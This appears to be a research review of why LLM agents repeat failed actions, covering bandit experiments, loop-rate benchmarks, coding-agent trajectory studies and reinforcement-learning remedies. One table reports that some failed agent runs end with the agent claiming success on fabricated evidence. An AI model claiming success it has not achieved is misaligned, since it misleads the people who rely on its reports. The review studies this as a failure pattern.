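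These studies explain retry loops only indirectly. Self-conditioning makes errors of any kind more frequent, while a retry loop repeats one particular action. In both tasks, the model also got no feedback that its earlier answers were wrong, whereas a failed command usually returns an error message. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. That estimate can't distinguish agents whose mistakes led to more mistakes from those that kept failing because the task was too hard.

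### Copying the past and settling too early

Experiments with repeated choices can test more directly whether a model picks an action because it has picked it before. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used bandit problems for this. In a typical problem, one of Google's Gemma 2 models had 50 turns to collect as much reward as possible by pressing one of ten buttons each turn. Each button gave a random reward around its own average, and the model's context listed its earlier presses and their rewards.

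To test for copying, Schmied and colleagues wrote histories of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if that button gave low rewards. The model with 27 billion weights did so only 14% of the time, and it became less certain as the number of repetitions grew. Among the experiments on repetition, this one is the closest to an identical retry, because the small model repeats an action from its history regardless of the result.

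The larger model had a different fault, which was that it was greedy, meaning it usually chose whichever button had given the highest reward so far. With ten buttons, the models with 9 and 27 billion weights tried only 6.5 of them on average, and hardly any new ones after the tenth turn. A greedy agent drops an action once another has done better, so it doesn't necessarily repeat a failure. But if it has tried only deploying, it will tend to deploy again even after a failure, because it has no better result from another action.

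The large model often made the greedy choice even when it had worked out a better one. Schmied and colleagues told it to follow a standard rule for bandit problems, which adds a bonus to each button's average reward, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed less often. The model worked out the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it still pressed the greedy button 58% of the time and the right one 21% of the time. Similarly, an agent might write that it should read the log, but then deploy again without reading it.

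Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, using the rewards from the buttons. For the smallest model, the share of buttons tried fell at first, then rose, ending 12% higher than before training. After histories with up to ten repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but after long repetitions it still often copied the repeated choice. An extra reward for pressing a button for the first time raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

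Without any training, the largest model improved to almost the level of the standard rule when it had to try every button once at the start, so its main weakness was in collecting information. The weaker models in the Battleship experiments, by contrast, hardly benefited from better questions until they also got help with using the answers. Using the information is simpler in a bandit problem, because the best choice is usually to press the button that has given the most reward.

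### Sunk costs

People often put more money into a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. If models have learned this habit from human text, an agent that has spent an hour on failed deployments might keep retrying just because of the time already spent. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a classic business exercise. The model first invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions. It then read how that division had performed and split another $20 million between the two.

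After bad results, the model gave the failing division an average of only $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had chosen that division itself, and slightly more, $5.18 million, if a predecessor had. People in the original experiment, by contrast, were most likely to persist with a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. In 500 trials as an adviser, the model never supported an executive's plan to put more money into a division that had done badly.

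Two other versions of the exercise produced the opposite result. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they favoured the failing division in 99.2% of trials. When one copy decided and the other only advised, the figure was 46.2%. These numbers may be unreliable. Barkett and colleagues report that the average share of money going to one of the divisions was 0.992 among equals, 0.462 with an adviser and 0.487 overall, but the two groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73.

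In the last version, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive had stock options that depended on the division, was going through a divorce, and was paying for a child's education. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. But Barkett and colleagues did not run a version of this story without the pressures, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The result may not even reflect sunk costs, because the stock options gave the executive a selfish reason to support the division.

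A single agent with a failed deployment is most like the model in the first version, which showed no sunk-cost effect. But models in the exercise make only one or two decisions based on a short description, so the results don't show how a model behaves after dozens of its own failed attempts. On this evidence, sunk costs are a weak explanation for ordinary retry loops, though they might matter when several agents decide together.

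### False observations and fewer loops

The lockbox experiments in *Probing an Embodied LLM* come closest to testing an agent that repeats failed actions and sees the results. The box has four joints with two positions each, and whether a joint can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has 20 moves to find out how the joints depend on each other and release the one that opens the box. If it tries a blocked joint, nothing moves, so it sees the same state as before.

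In one experiment, a robot carried out moves that OpenAI's o1 had chosen. The model opened the box in 8 of 10 trials, whether it received camera images or an exact description of the joints. Its successes took up to 11 moves with ordinary colour images and up to 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the result of a move about 22% of the time from the images and only 5% from the description. With ten trials each, the difference in moves could be due to chance.

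The researchers then used a simulation to test whether the misreadings themselves might help. They had GPT-4o choose the moves and, with a set probability, told it the opposite of what had happened. With accurate reports, it opened the box in 7 of 30 trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded in about 20 of 30. At higher rates, it succeeded less often.

Loops followed the reverse pattern. The researchers counted a trial as containing a loop if GPT-4o repeated any sequence of three or more actions. About 80% of trials with accurate reports contained a loop, and loops were about 26% less common when 40% of the reports were false. Because the researchers controlled the rate of false reports, the simulation is fairly good evidence that moderate noise made GPT-4o more successful at this task. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o succeeded more often because it looped less. Trials that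 end early in success have fewer moves in which a loop could appear, so success may have reduced the loops instead.

If noise does break loops, a likely explanation is that it changes the context. An agent that reads the same state after every failed move has no new text to prompt a different choice, and a false report supplies some. A higher temperature may work similarly, by adding randomness to the model's choices instead of its observations. Neither gives the agent information about which joint is blocking the others. Accurate reports were not the real problem either, since a simple trial-and-error strategy modelled on human behaviour received exact descriptions of the joints and opened the physical box every time.

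### Stronger models

Whether larger models repeat themselves less seems to depend on what they repeat. Larger models looped less within each family that Pipis and colleagues compared at several sizes, while Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship between looping and size. The second group's own figures suggest a reason for the disagreement, because they separate loops of sentences from loops of digits:

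| Model | Problems with sentence loops | Problems with digit loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 45% | 17% |
| Qwen 14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 37% | 19% |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 26% |

Sentence loops became rarer as model size increased in both families, but digit loops did not consistently become rarer. A repeated command is more like a sentence than an endless decimal, so the decline in sentence loops is probably the more relevant trend for agents. With reasoning switched on, two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on only about 5% of the problems, and nearly all of those were digit loops.

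Larger size helps with some of the other causes more than others. Copying the most frequent action was almost universal in the smallest Gemma 2 model and uncommon in the largest, but the largest was still greedy. Self-conditioning persisted in the largest models that answered without reasoning, but much smaller models that reasoned first did not show it.

However, reasoning can itself make loops more likely. Qwen3-8B produced sentence loops on 10% of problems, compared with 2% for the base version, which had no training in reasoning. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models loop more because their training text contains many restatements and fresh starts, which are the easy steps in the researchers' theory. They also found that, at temperature 0, a Phi-4 reasoning model looped about as often (43% of attempts) as a version with some additional reinforcement learning (45%).

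## What records of agent runs show

The experiments on repetition used short tasks, often designed to make models loop. Records of agent runs in software repair, web browsing and computer security show what agents do on longer and messier work. Researchers have counted loops in these records and compared successful runs with failed ones. The counts depend on how a loop is defined, and the comparisons can mislead because agents fail mostly on hard tasks, where they also behave differently.

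### How often agents loop

In the joint testing exercise, AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission gave computer security puzzles to two openly released models, identified only as E and F. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text, for example by breaking a cipher. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28.9% of Model E's samples and 12.4% of Model F's contained a loop, meaning at least three identical tool calls in a row. Consecutive reasoning steps with more than 75% of their text in common appeared in 55.3% of Model E's samples and 3.6% of Model F's.

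Model E nevertheless solved more puzzles. It succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on the easier set and 10.5% on the harder set, compared with 56.5% and 8.2% for Model F. Model F may have looped less partly because it stopped sooner. It abandoned about 40% of the runs it failed, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10%. On the harder puzzles, Model E used up its text allowance in about 81% of failed attempts, and doubling the allowance hardly helped. A longer run has more chances to contain three identical calls, so a low loop rate can reflect giving up early as well as good diagnosis.

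Some of the repetition may also have been reasonable. In one example of a loop, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which was progress if each command moved it to a new place. In another, the agent tried to give up, got no response, and repeated the same words. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files and failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Both agents failed one puzzle in all ten attempts. In the run the testers examined, the agent could not download a file because the test machine failed to look up the file's web address. An identical retry could not have fixed a persistent fault of this kind, but the agent had not caused it.

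When the testers raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct tool messages per attempt rose by about 142%, but its average score fell by about 39%. The randomness added by a higher temperature can break a loop, as the earlier experiments suggested, but here it also led to many useless actions.

#### Counting wasted actions

*TIDE* measures the share of an agent's actions that it spends in loops. Only immediate repeats of a cycle count. If a repeated cycle starts in state *i* and ends in state *j*, it contains *j* − *i* actions, and

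loop ratio = Σ (*j* − *i*) / total number of actions

where the sum covers all repeated cycles. Suppose an agent opens and closes the same drawer three times in a run of ten actions. The first opening and closing may have been a sensible look inside, so only the other four actions count, and the loop ratio is 40%. A single action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one, so four identical failed deployments contribute three looped actions.

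*TIDE* reports this ratio for 17 models on five text-based tasks: household chores, online shopping, stacking blocks, crossing a grid with holes, and Sudoku. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Household | Shopping | Blocks | Grid | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.4% | 17.5% | 51.0% | 63.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 0.3% | 36.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% | 22.5% |
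| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 4.4% | 4.5% | 28.5% | 9.8% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.5% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 37.7% | 4.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.5% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Larger models mostly looped less than smaller ones in the same family, though on the grid, for example, the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model looped more than the 4-billion-weight one. Written reasoning helped the smaller model on some tasks and hurt it on others. The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are especially relevant to diagnosis. It hardly looped on the three puzzles, where the agent can work out the solution from what it already sees, but spent more than 9% of its actions in loops on the two tasks where it had to search for information.

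Agents that operate a phone or desktop computer through its screen looped more. On a set of phone tasks, 44.8% of the actions taken by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for this purpose, were part of loops. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was only 1.4% on one set of desktop tasks but 21.6% on another, which was limited to Windows. In one set of desktop tasks, clicks made up 31% to 57% of the looped actions, depending on the agent. *TIDE* suggests that the agents had trouble finding the right place to click. An agent may have the right plan and still loop because it keeps missing a button.

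#### Frozen at the third and sixth repetition

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do once an agent is already repeating an action. The researchers ran agents on tasks in simulated websites and searched the trajectories for repeated actions. After discarding cases where the website had malfunctioned, they saved the agent's context at the third repetition, and in some cases at the sixth. They then gave each saved context to a range of models and asked for one more action. In one case, the agent had clicked a page link that did not exist three times.

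Another model, o4-mini, judged the responses. It gave no points for repeating the action again, one for doing something else without mentioning the repetition, and two for recognising the repetition and changing course. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got no points in 22.7% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 32.5%, GPT-4o in 34.5%, GPT-4o mini in 43.5% and Llama 3.1 70B in 59.1%. Size made little difference among three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights, which got no points in 31% to 35% of cases. Across all the benchmark's tests, the judge agreed with people on only about 76% of a sample, so small gaps between models mean little.

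These percentages combine the third and sixth repetitions, so they do not show whether a loop becomes harder to leave. If GPT-4o had a 34.5% chance of continuing at every step, regardless of earlier steps, about 4% of loops that reached three repetitions would reach six. If instead it always continued in 34.5% of situations and never in the others, 34.5% of loops would run until something outside the model stopped them. The experiments on self-reinforcing repetition suggest that the first calculation underestimates how many loops continue.

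### Why the rates are not comparable

The three measures define repetition differently and also divide by different things:

| Source | What counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Three or more identical tool calls in a row | Attempts at a task |
| *TIDE* | Immediate repeats of a cycle that returns to an earlier state | Actions |
| Zhang and colleagues | One more repetition after at least three | Saved situations |

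Three measures of repetition can give very different figures for the same run, all of them correct. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions to finish a job. Its first three are identical deployments that fail with the same message. It then reads the log, renews the credential and eventually succeeds. Under the rule of the joint exercise, the rate is 100%, because the agent's only attempt contains a loop. Its loop ratio is 2/20, or 10%. Measured from the context after the third failure, its rate of continued repetition is 0%, because its next action is to read the log.

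The measures can also rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that alternates between restarting a server and deploying never makes the same call twice in a row, so the joint exercise's rule misses it, but its loop ratio can be very high. The same rule flags an agent that walks north through three rooms, even though its loop ratio is zero. None of the measures reliably detects an agent that tries a different useless repair each time.

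Other studies sort failures by the ability the agent lacked. *TRACE*, a classification of failures that shares its name with the turn-scoring method mentioned earlier, covers around 10,000 trajectories from four sets of tasks. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5, Llama 3.3 70B and three small Qwen3 models. *TRACE* divides their failures into faults in planning and acting, in monitoring progress, and in judging the outcome. The monitoring group would presumably include agents that fail to notice they are stuck, but also agents that lose track of a customer's order without repeating anything, so its size would not show how often agents loop.

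### Longer runs and harder tasks

The largest body of evidence on how successful runs differ from failed ones comes from coding. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Each task is a real bug from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the agent has fixed it. The agents combined eight harnesses with 14 models, including Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Kimi K2 and Doubao. Individual agents solved between 15% and 79% of the tasks.

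According to Mehtiyev and Assunção, a November 2025 study by Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed coding runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern in all 19 agents they studied, with failed runs 14% to 112% longer. This may suggest that agents fail by repeating the same steps without making progress.

But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, which agents fail more often. To remove the effect of difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The relation then reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

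A small invented example shows how both results can be true. A careful agent and a hasty one attempt three tasks:

| Task | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Solves it in 30 steps | Solves it in 20 steps |
| Medium | Solves it in 45 steps | Fails after 35 steps |
| Hard | Fails after 60 steps | Fails after 50 steps |

Both agents took more steps on average when they failed than when they succeeded. The careful agent averaged 60 steps in failed runs and 37.5 in successful ones, while the hasty agent averaged 42.5 and 20. On the medium task, the only one where their results differ, the careful agent succeeded but took more steps than the hasty agent, which failed. Stopping every run after 40 steps because long runs tend to fail would have turned that success into a failure.

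The second comparison also has a weakness. It holds the task constant but compares different agents, and the stronger agents may take more steps for reasons unrelated to their success. Holding both the task and the agent constant would require several runs of each agent on each task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one.

The joint exercise had ten, and about half of the easier puzzles produced both successes and failures (57% for Model F and 49% for Model E). Seah and colleagues report that failed attempts contained more than four times as many messages as successful ones, but this figure pools all the puzzles, so it has the same problem as the older coding results. Their finding that an automated reader flagged repetitive actions much more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones also has this problem.

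### Reading before editing

How agents used their steps distinguished strong agents from weak ones better than how many steps they took. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later tended to solve a larger share of tasks (correlation 0.68). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent more of their run on validation, such as running tests or scripts that reproduce the bug, tended to solve more (0.50).

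Two 32-step runs on the same bug illustrate the difference. Kimi K2 read the code first, then made a series of failed edits and tests before passing a test and submitting its repair. GPT-4 edited the code at step 1 and alternated between edits and errors for the rest of the run. Both agents seem to have entered a retry loop, but only Kimi K2 got out of it. Reading the code first may have helped it interpret the errors, but two runs by different models aren't enough to establish this.

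Doubao, running in the Trae harness, solved 78% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation. Its edits were usually right the first time, so a test would seldom have changed its next action, and in decision theory such a test has little value. The correlation therefore does not mean that every agent should test more.

#### Fixed habits

Mehtiyev and Assunção also conclude that agents do not adapt their strategy to the task. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately on every kind of task, while Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness waited until about step 9.5 to edit. Strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation and weak agents spent 12% to 19%, regardless of how many lines the correct repair changed. This resembles the fixed habits in the controlled experiments, where a trained agent always tested a file's format first, even when guessing was better.

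The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the number of changed lines is a poor measure of how difficult a task is. In the same study, 55 of the 500 tasks were not solved by any agent, and 12 of these needed changes of at most ten lines in a single file. An agent also has little reason to check more just because the eventual repair will be long. All the agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so they did respond to difficulty in one respect.

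The 12 short but unsolved tasks also show that gathering information has limits. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10, but usually repaired a symptom instead of the cause. In one case, saving and reloading a chart on certain screens doubled its resolution each time. The correct three-line repair restored the original value before saving. The agent understood that the value doubled, but edited four other files trying to stop the display code from changing it. Agents' repairs on these tasks passed the agents' own checks but failed the hidden tests, so more checks of the same kind would only have made the agent more confident in a wrong repair.

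### Errors that surface late

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked more closely at how runs go wrong. They collected 1,794 complete trajectories, including 1,184 failures, on 89 command-line tasks. They ran each of seven models in three harnesses. Three were closed models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), and four had open weights (Devstral 2, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and two people independently read every failed trajectory and settled the labels.

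For each failed run, the annotators marked three steps: the decisive error, the point of no return (after which the agent never got back on course), and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. Within a single run, the median gap between the error and the point of no return was only one step, much shorter than the difference between these medians suggests. In 39% of failed runs, the agent had no step in which to recover.

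In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent proceeded as if the command had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to record the finished work. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have revealed the mistake, but the agent had seen no sign of failure to prompt a diagnosis. Good checking therefore includes deciding when an apparent success needs confirmation, as well as reading the log after a failure.

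The annotators also classified the cause of each decisive error. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent misused or neglected available information, which Zhao and colleagues call an epistemic error. The largest group of these, 30.7% of all failed runs, involved false premises, where the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. In another 14.9%, the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8% of failed runs, and the environment for most of the rest.

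An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro kept calling a missing program because it misread a message. It was informed that "sudo", which runs commands with administrator rights, was not installed, but took this to mean that it lacked permission to create a folder. It used sudo in three more commands, the last two of them identical, and got the same message each time. It eventually set up the folder in the wrong place. The first message was enough to identify the problem, so the agent needed to interpret its evidence better rather than collect more.

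These labels depend on hindsight, because the annotators knew that the run had failed when they chose the decisive error. "Beyond recovery" means only that this agent did not recover, and another attempt from the same step might have succeeded. Still, it seems hard to recognise a lost run in time. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each was already lost. When it judged a run lost, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 18.2% of the lost runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements.

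### After the point of no return

Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after they were beyond recovery. Zhao and colleagues sorted all the failed runs by what the agent mainly did next:

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
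| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem and repeating the same approach are both retries in the broad sense, because neither addresses the cause of failure. Together, they were the main behaviour in 39% of failed runs and accounted for 68% of wasted steps. Repairs of the wrong problem wasted more steps than repetition did, although a search for identical commands would miss most of these repairs. Useless checks were the most common behaviour, but on these tasks they wasted far fewer steps than retries did. The table covers only the part of each run after success had become unlikely.

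The shares may understate looping. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs but excluded 1,197 that ended abnormally or did not finish. They attribute these failures mainly to infrastructure and harness problems, but acknowledge that excluding runs that hit a time limit may bias the results. An agent caught in a loop is more likely than others to hit such a limit.

#### How successful runs recover

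In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. The median recovery took 5 steps, while the median unsuccessful attempt to recover lasted 12. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, while in failed runs they did so before the run was beyond recovery in 37% of cases.

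This is weaker evidence that heeding errors leads to success than it appears, because the comparison is uneven. A successful run never passes a point of no return, so a response at any step counts. In a failed run, only responses before that point count, and that point often came before any visible signal. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if agents in both groups reacted equally well to each message they saw.

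Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting how long an agent keeps trying to recover, since successful recoveries are short. The recovery times have a similar problem, though, because easy errors take fewer steps to fix and are also more likely to get fixed. A limit of five steps would cut off half of the recoveries that eventually succeeded. Whether it would still save resources depends on how many attempts it stopped that would have failed anyway and on the resources each step uses, and neither can be worked out from the two medians.

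### Better models or better habits

It is hard to draw lessons from these records, mainly because better models may both check more and succeed more. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and solved 15% of the coding tasks, while agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 read first and solved 78% to 79%. But Opus 4.5 is much newer and also better at understanding code, writing repairs and interpreting test results. If Claude 3 Opus had to read for nine steps before editing, it might solve more tasks, or it might make the same bad edits later.

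The amount of checking seems to depend largely on the model. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the same model in two harnesses, one with about 350 characters of instructions and the other with 5,602 characters that set out an eight-phase procedure. The instructions changed which tools the model used, but it performed almost the same number of validation actions, 18.2 per run in one harness and 20.0 in the other. Agents with the same model but different harnesses had the same outcome on 71% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for agents with the same harness but different models.

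Studies disagree about how much the harness affects results. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19% of tasks in one harness and 40% in another, while GPT-5 ranged from 34% to 45%. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the difference between harnesses shrank from 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since repairing a bug in an existing project requires different things from a harness than running a wide range of commands. Either way, comparing two agents that differ in both model and harness cannot isolate the effect of their habits.

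Comparing agents that succeed equally often can reduce the problem. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, did this with part of a collection of 143,209 runs by 117 models. They found 60 pairs of agents with the same harness, different models and success rates within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent on exploring and reading, the number of test runs and the number of consecutive repeated failures. All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 on at least three. When they split a single agent's runs in half, the halves differed on three or more measures less than 1% of the time, so chance does not explain the result.

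Equally successful agents can therefore work in quite different ways. This limits what we can conclude from Mehtiyev and Assunção's correlations, which came from agents with success rates between 15% and 79%. Editing too early may distinguish weak agents from strong ones, but there seems to be no single right amount of reading or testing among agents of similar strength.

Badertdinov and Golubev also compared the same model in the same harness at different settings for reasoning effort. From the lowest setting to the highest, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 31.3 to 54.4 actions per run, and more than half of the added actions were exploring and reading. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed the state of its work after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The model's weights did not change, so they do not completely determine how much it checks. But higher effort also means more reasoning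 before each action, so even if success rises with effort, the extra checks may not be the reason. Testing this would require changing how much an agent checks while keeping everything else the same.

### Loops in newer systems

Most measured loop rates are for models from 2024 and 2025. The strongest of these almost never looped on text puzzles, but many agents still looped often when operating a screen. The records of Badertdinov and Golubev extend to newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their measure of repeated failure also suits retries better than a count of identical calls. It counts adjacent attempts only if both failed and had essentially the same operation, command and file paths, so it does not count an agent that is only waiting for a deployment to finish.

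Their results suggest that newer models do not use extra actions mainly to repeat themselves. They counted the actions an agent took after its last edit to the program or its last passing test, whichever came later. For Claude Opus 4.8, this unproductive stretch was half an action shorter at the highest effort setting than at the lowest, although the whole run was 23 actions longer. GPT-5.6 Sol took only 12.8 actions per run, about half as many as GPT-5.4 on the same tasks, which leaves less room for long loops. But Claude Opus 5 took 47.6 actions, more than Opus 4.8 in the same harness.

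METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that late-2026 systems can complete much longer tasks than their predecessors. An agent that regularly got stuck in an endless loop could hardly do this, so such loops have probably become rare in the strongest systems. Shorter loops could still be common, because an agent can occasionally waste a few minutes on retries and still finish a day's work. Success on long tasks is also weak evidence about repeated attempts to fix the wrong problem, which wasted the most steps in the runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated. An agent that tries a different fix each time may never repeat a command, even if it keeps the same mistaken diagnosis throughout.

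## Training on task success alone

Training experiments can directly change a model's behavior, while records of finished runs only show it. The simplest experiment rewards an agent only for completing its task and tests whether it learns to look for information.

In theory, training on task success alone should teach an agent to make useful checks. Suppose an agent in training opens the log in half of its deployment runs, and succeeds in 80% of those runs but only 30% of the others. Its average success rate is 55%, so runs with a log check score 25 points above average and the rest score 25 points below. Training then makes the check more likely, although nobody rewards the check itself. In practice, the results are mixed. For example, the agent that Ding and colleagues trained on data files still always tested before running its program, even when guessing was better.

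### Lucky guesses

A lucky guess earns as much reward as a justified answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lifts cups to find a hidden object. When two cups remain, a guess is right half the time, and the agent could make sure by lifting one more. Lifting the cup earns more reward on average, but each lucky guess reinforces guessing, so training needs enough runs for the difference in average reward to show.

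Sin and colleagues trained three small models that can read images on seven games and search tasks. Before training, the models gave 64% to 97% of their answers on these tasks too early, while the evidence still left real doubt. Training on outcomes alone lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second model to predict the final reward from each point in a run. Most of the drop came from two sets of tasks that the models had not trained on. On the training tasks, GRPO raised accuracy by 6 points for one model and hardly at all for the other two. The training runs were short, with at most 50 updates, so they don't rule out better results from longer ones.

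PPO can pass a final reward back to earlier turns, but *ECHO* (2026) points out that this does not show whether an action reduced uncertainty when the agent took it.

### Information self-locking

A check raises success only if the agent uses what it finds. In the deployment example, let *a* be the share of runs in which the agent opens the log, and *b* the probability that it interprets the log correctly. If a misread log is no better than no log, the success rate is

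0.3 + 0.5*ab*

If *a* and *b* are both 10%, raising either one to 20% adds only half a percentage point to the success rate. If the other is 80%, the same increase adds 4 points. An agent that rarely opens the log and usually misreads it therefore gets almost no training signal to open it more often or read it more accurately, even though doing both would raise its success rate from about 30% to 80%.

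Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, call this trap information self-locking. They separate action selection, which determines what evidence the agent receives, from belief tracking, which determines how it interprets that evidence. If belief tracking is poor, the answer to a good question doesn't improve the result, so the question gets no credit. Poor action selection leaves the agent with little evidence to practise updating its beliefs on. An earlier paper on reinforcement learning, *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020), described much the same difficulty as a "chicken-and-egg problem".

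Zou and colleagues looked for the trap in two tasks. In one, the agent infers how much a user cares about each attribute of a film by asking which of two films the user prefers. A comparison is informative only if each film is better on some attribute, since otherwise the answer is obvious. In the other, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and chooses among four answers to a medical question. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, the reward rose, but the agent's questions did not become more informative and its belief tracking improved only a little.

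They then kept the agent's questions fixed and had a hand-written rule or a stronger model track beliefs instead. The informativeness of the questions correlated much more strongly with reward than when the agent interpreted the answers itself. The agent's questions had therefore been useful, even though its own reward hardly reflected their usefulness.

#### Replacing every answer with "Unknown"

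To find out how much the agent relied on the patient, Zou and colleagues replaced every answer in MediQ with "Unknown":

| | Accuracy with real answers | Accuracy with only "Unknown" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

The trained agent relied less on the patient's answers. Training raised accuracy by 19.75 points with real answers and by 25 points without them, so better use of the answers can't explain the improvement. A measure of how consistently the agent kept to its earlier judgement also rose, from 78.7 to 92.8.

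This does not necessarily make it a worse agent. The task begins with a description of the case, and an agent that learns to get more from it needs the answers less. The agent may also have learned to cope with patients who cannot answer, since such replies occur in training too. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because in the study's main results, accuracy after ordinary PPO training is 50.5% for Qwen and 63.5% for a Llama model, and neither matches the 61% in this test.

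#### How strong is the trap?

Zou and colleagues also prove a limit on how quickly an agent can escape. Let *I* be the amount of information the agent's actions would give a perfect reasoner, and *C* the progress its own beliefs make towards the truth. While both are low, one training step of size η can raise them by at most about

- ηα*C* for *I*
- η(β₁*I* + β₂*C*) for *C*

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. Action selection can therefore improve only as fast as belief tracking allows, while belief tracking can still improve somewhat by itself.

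The proof needs several assumptions. One is that the agent's current level of belief tracking limits how much it can learn from any single observation, which comes close to assuming part of the result. The limits also allow exponential growth, so an agent that starts ten times weaker needs a fixed number of extra steps, not ten times as many. The theorem explains a slow start, but it doesn't show that an agent will stay stuck however long it trains.

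### Shifting credit within a run

Zou and colleagues' remedy, AReW, keeps the outcome reward but redistributes credit among the steps of a run. A simple rule marks each step as good, bad or neutral. If a run has *P* good steps and *N* bad ones, the method adds λ/*P* to each good step's credit and subtracts λ/*N* from each bad step's, where λ sets the strength of the correction. These changes sum to zero over the run.

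In the failed deployment attempt described earlier, the agent retried twice, found the expired credential in the log and then mistyped the new one. If one attempt in four succeeded, every step here gets a credit of −0.25. If the rule then marks the retries as bad, reading the log as good and the typing error as neutral, and λ is 0.3, each retry gets −0.40, the typing error stays at −0.25, and reading the log gets +0.05. Training therefore slightly encourages the check even though the attempt failed.

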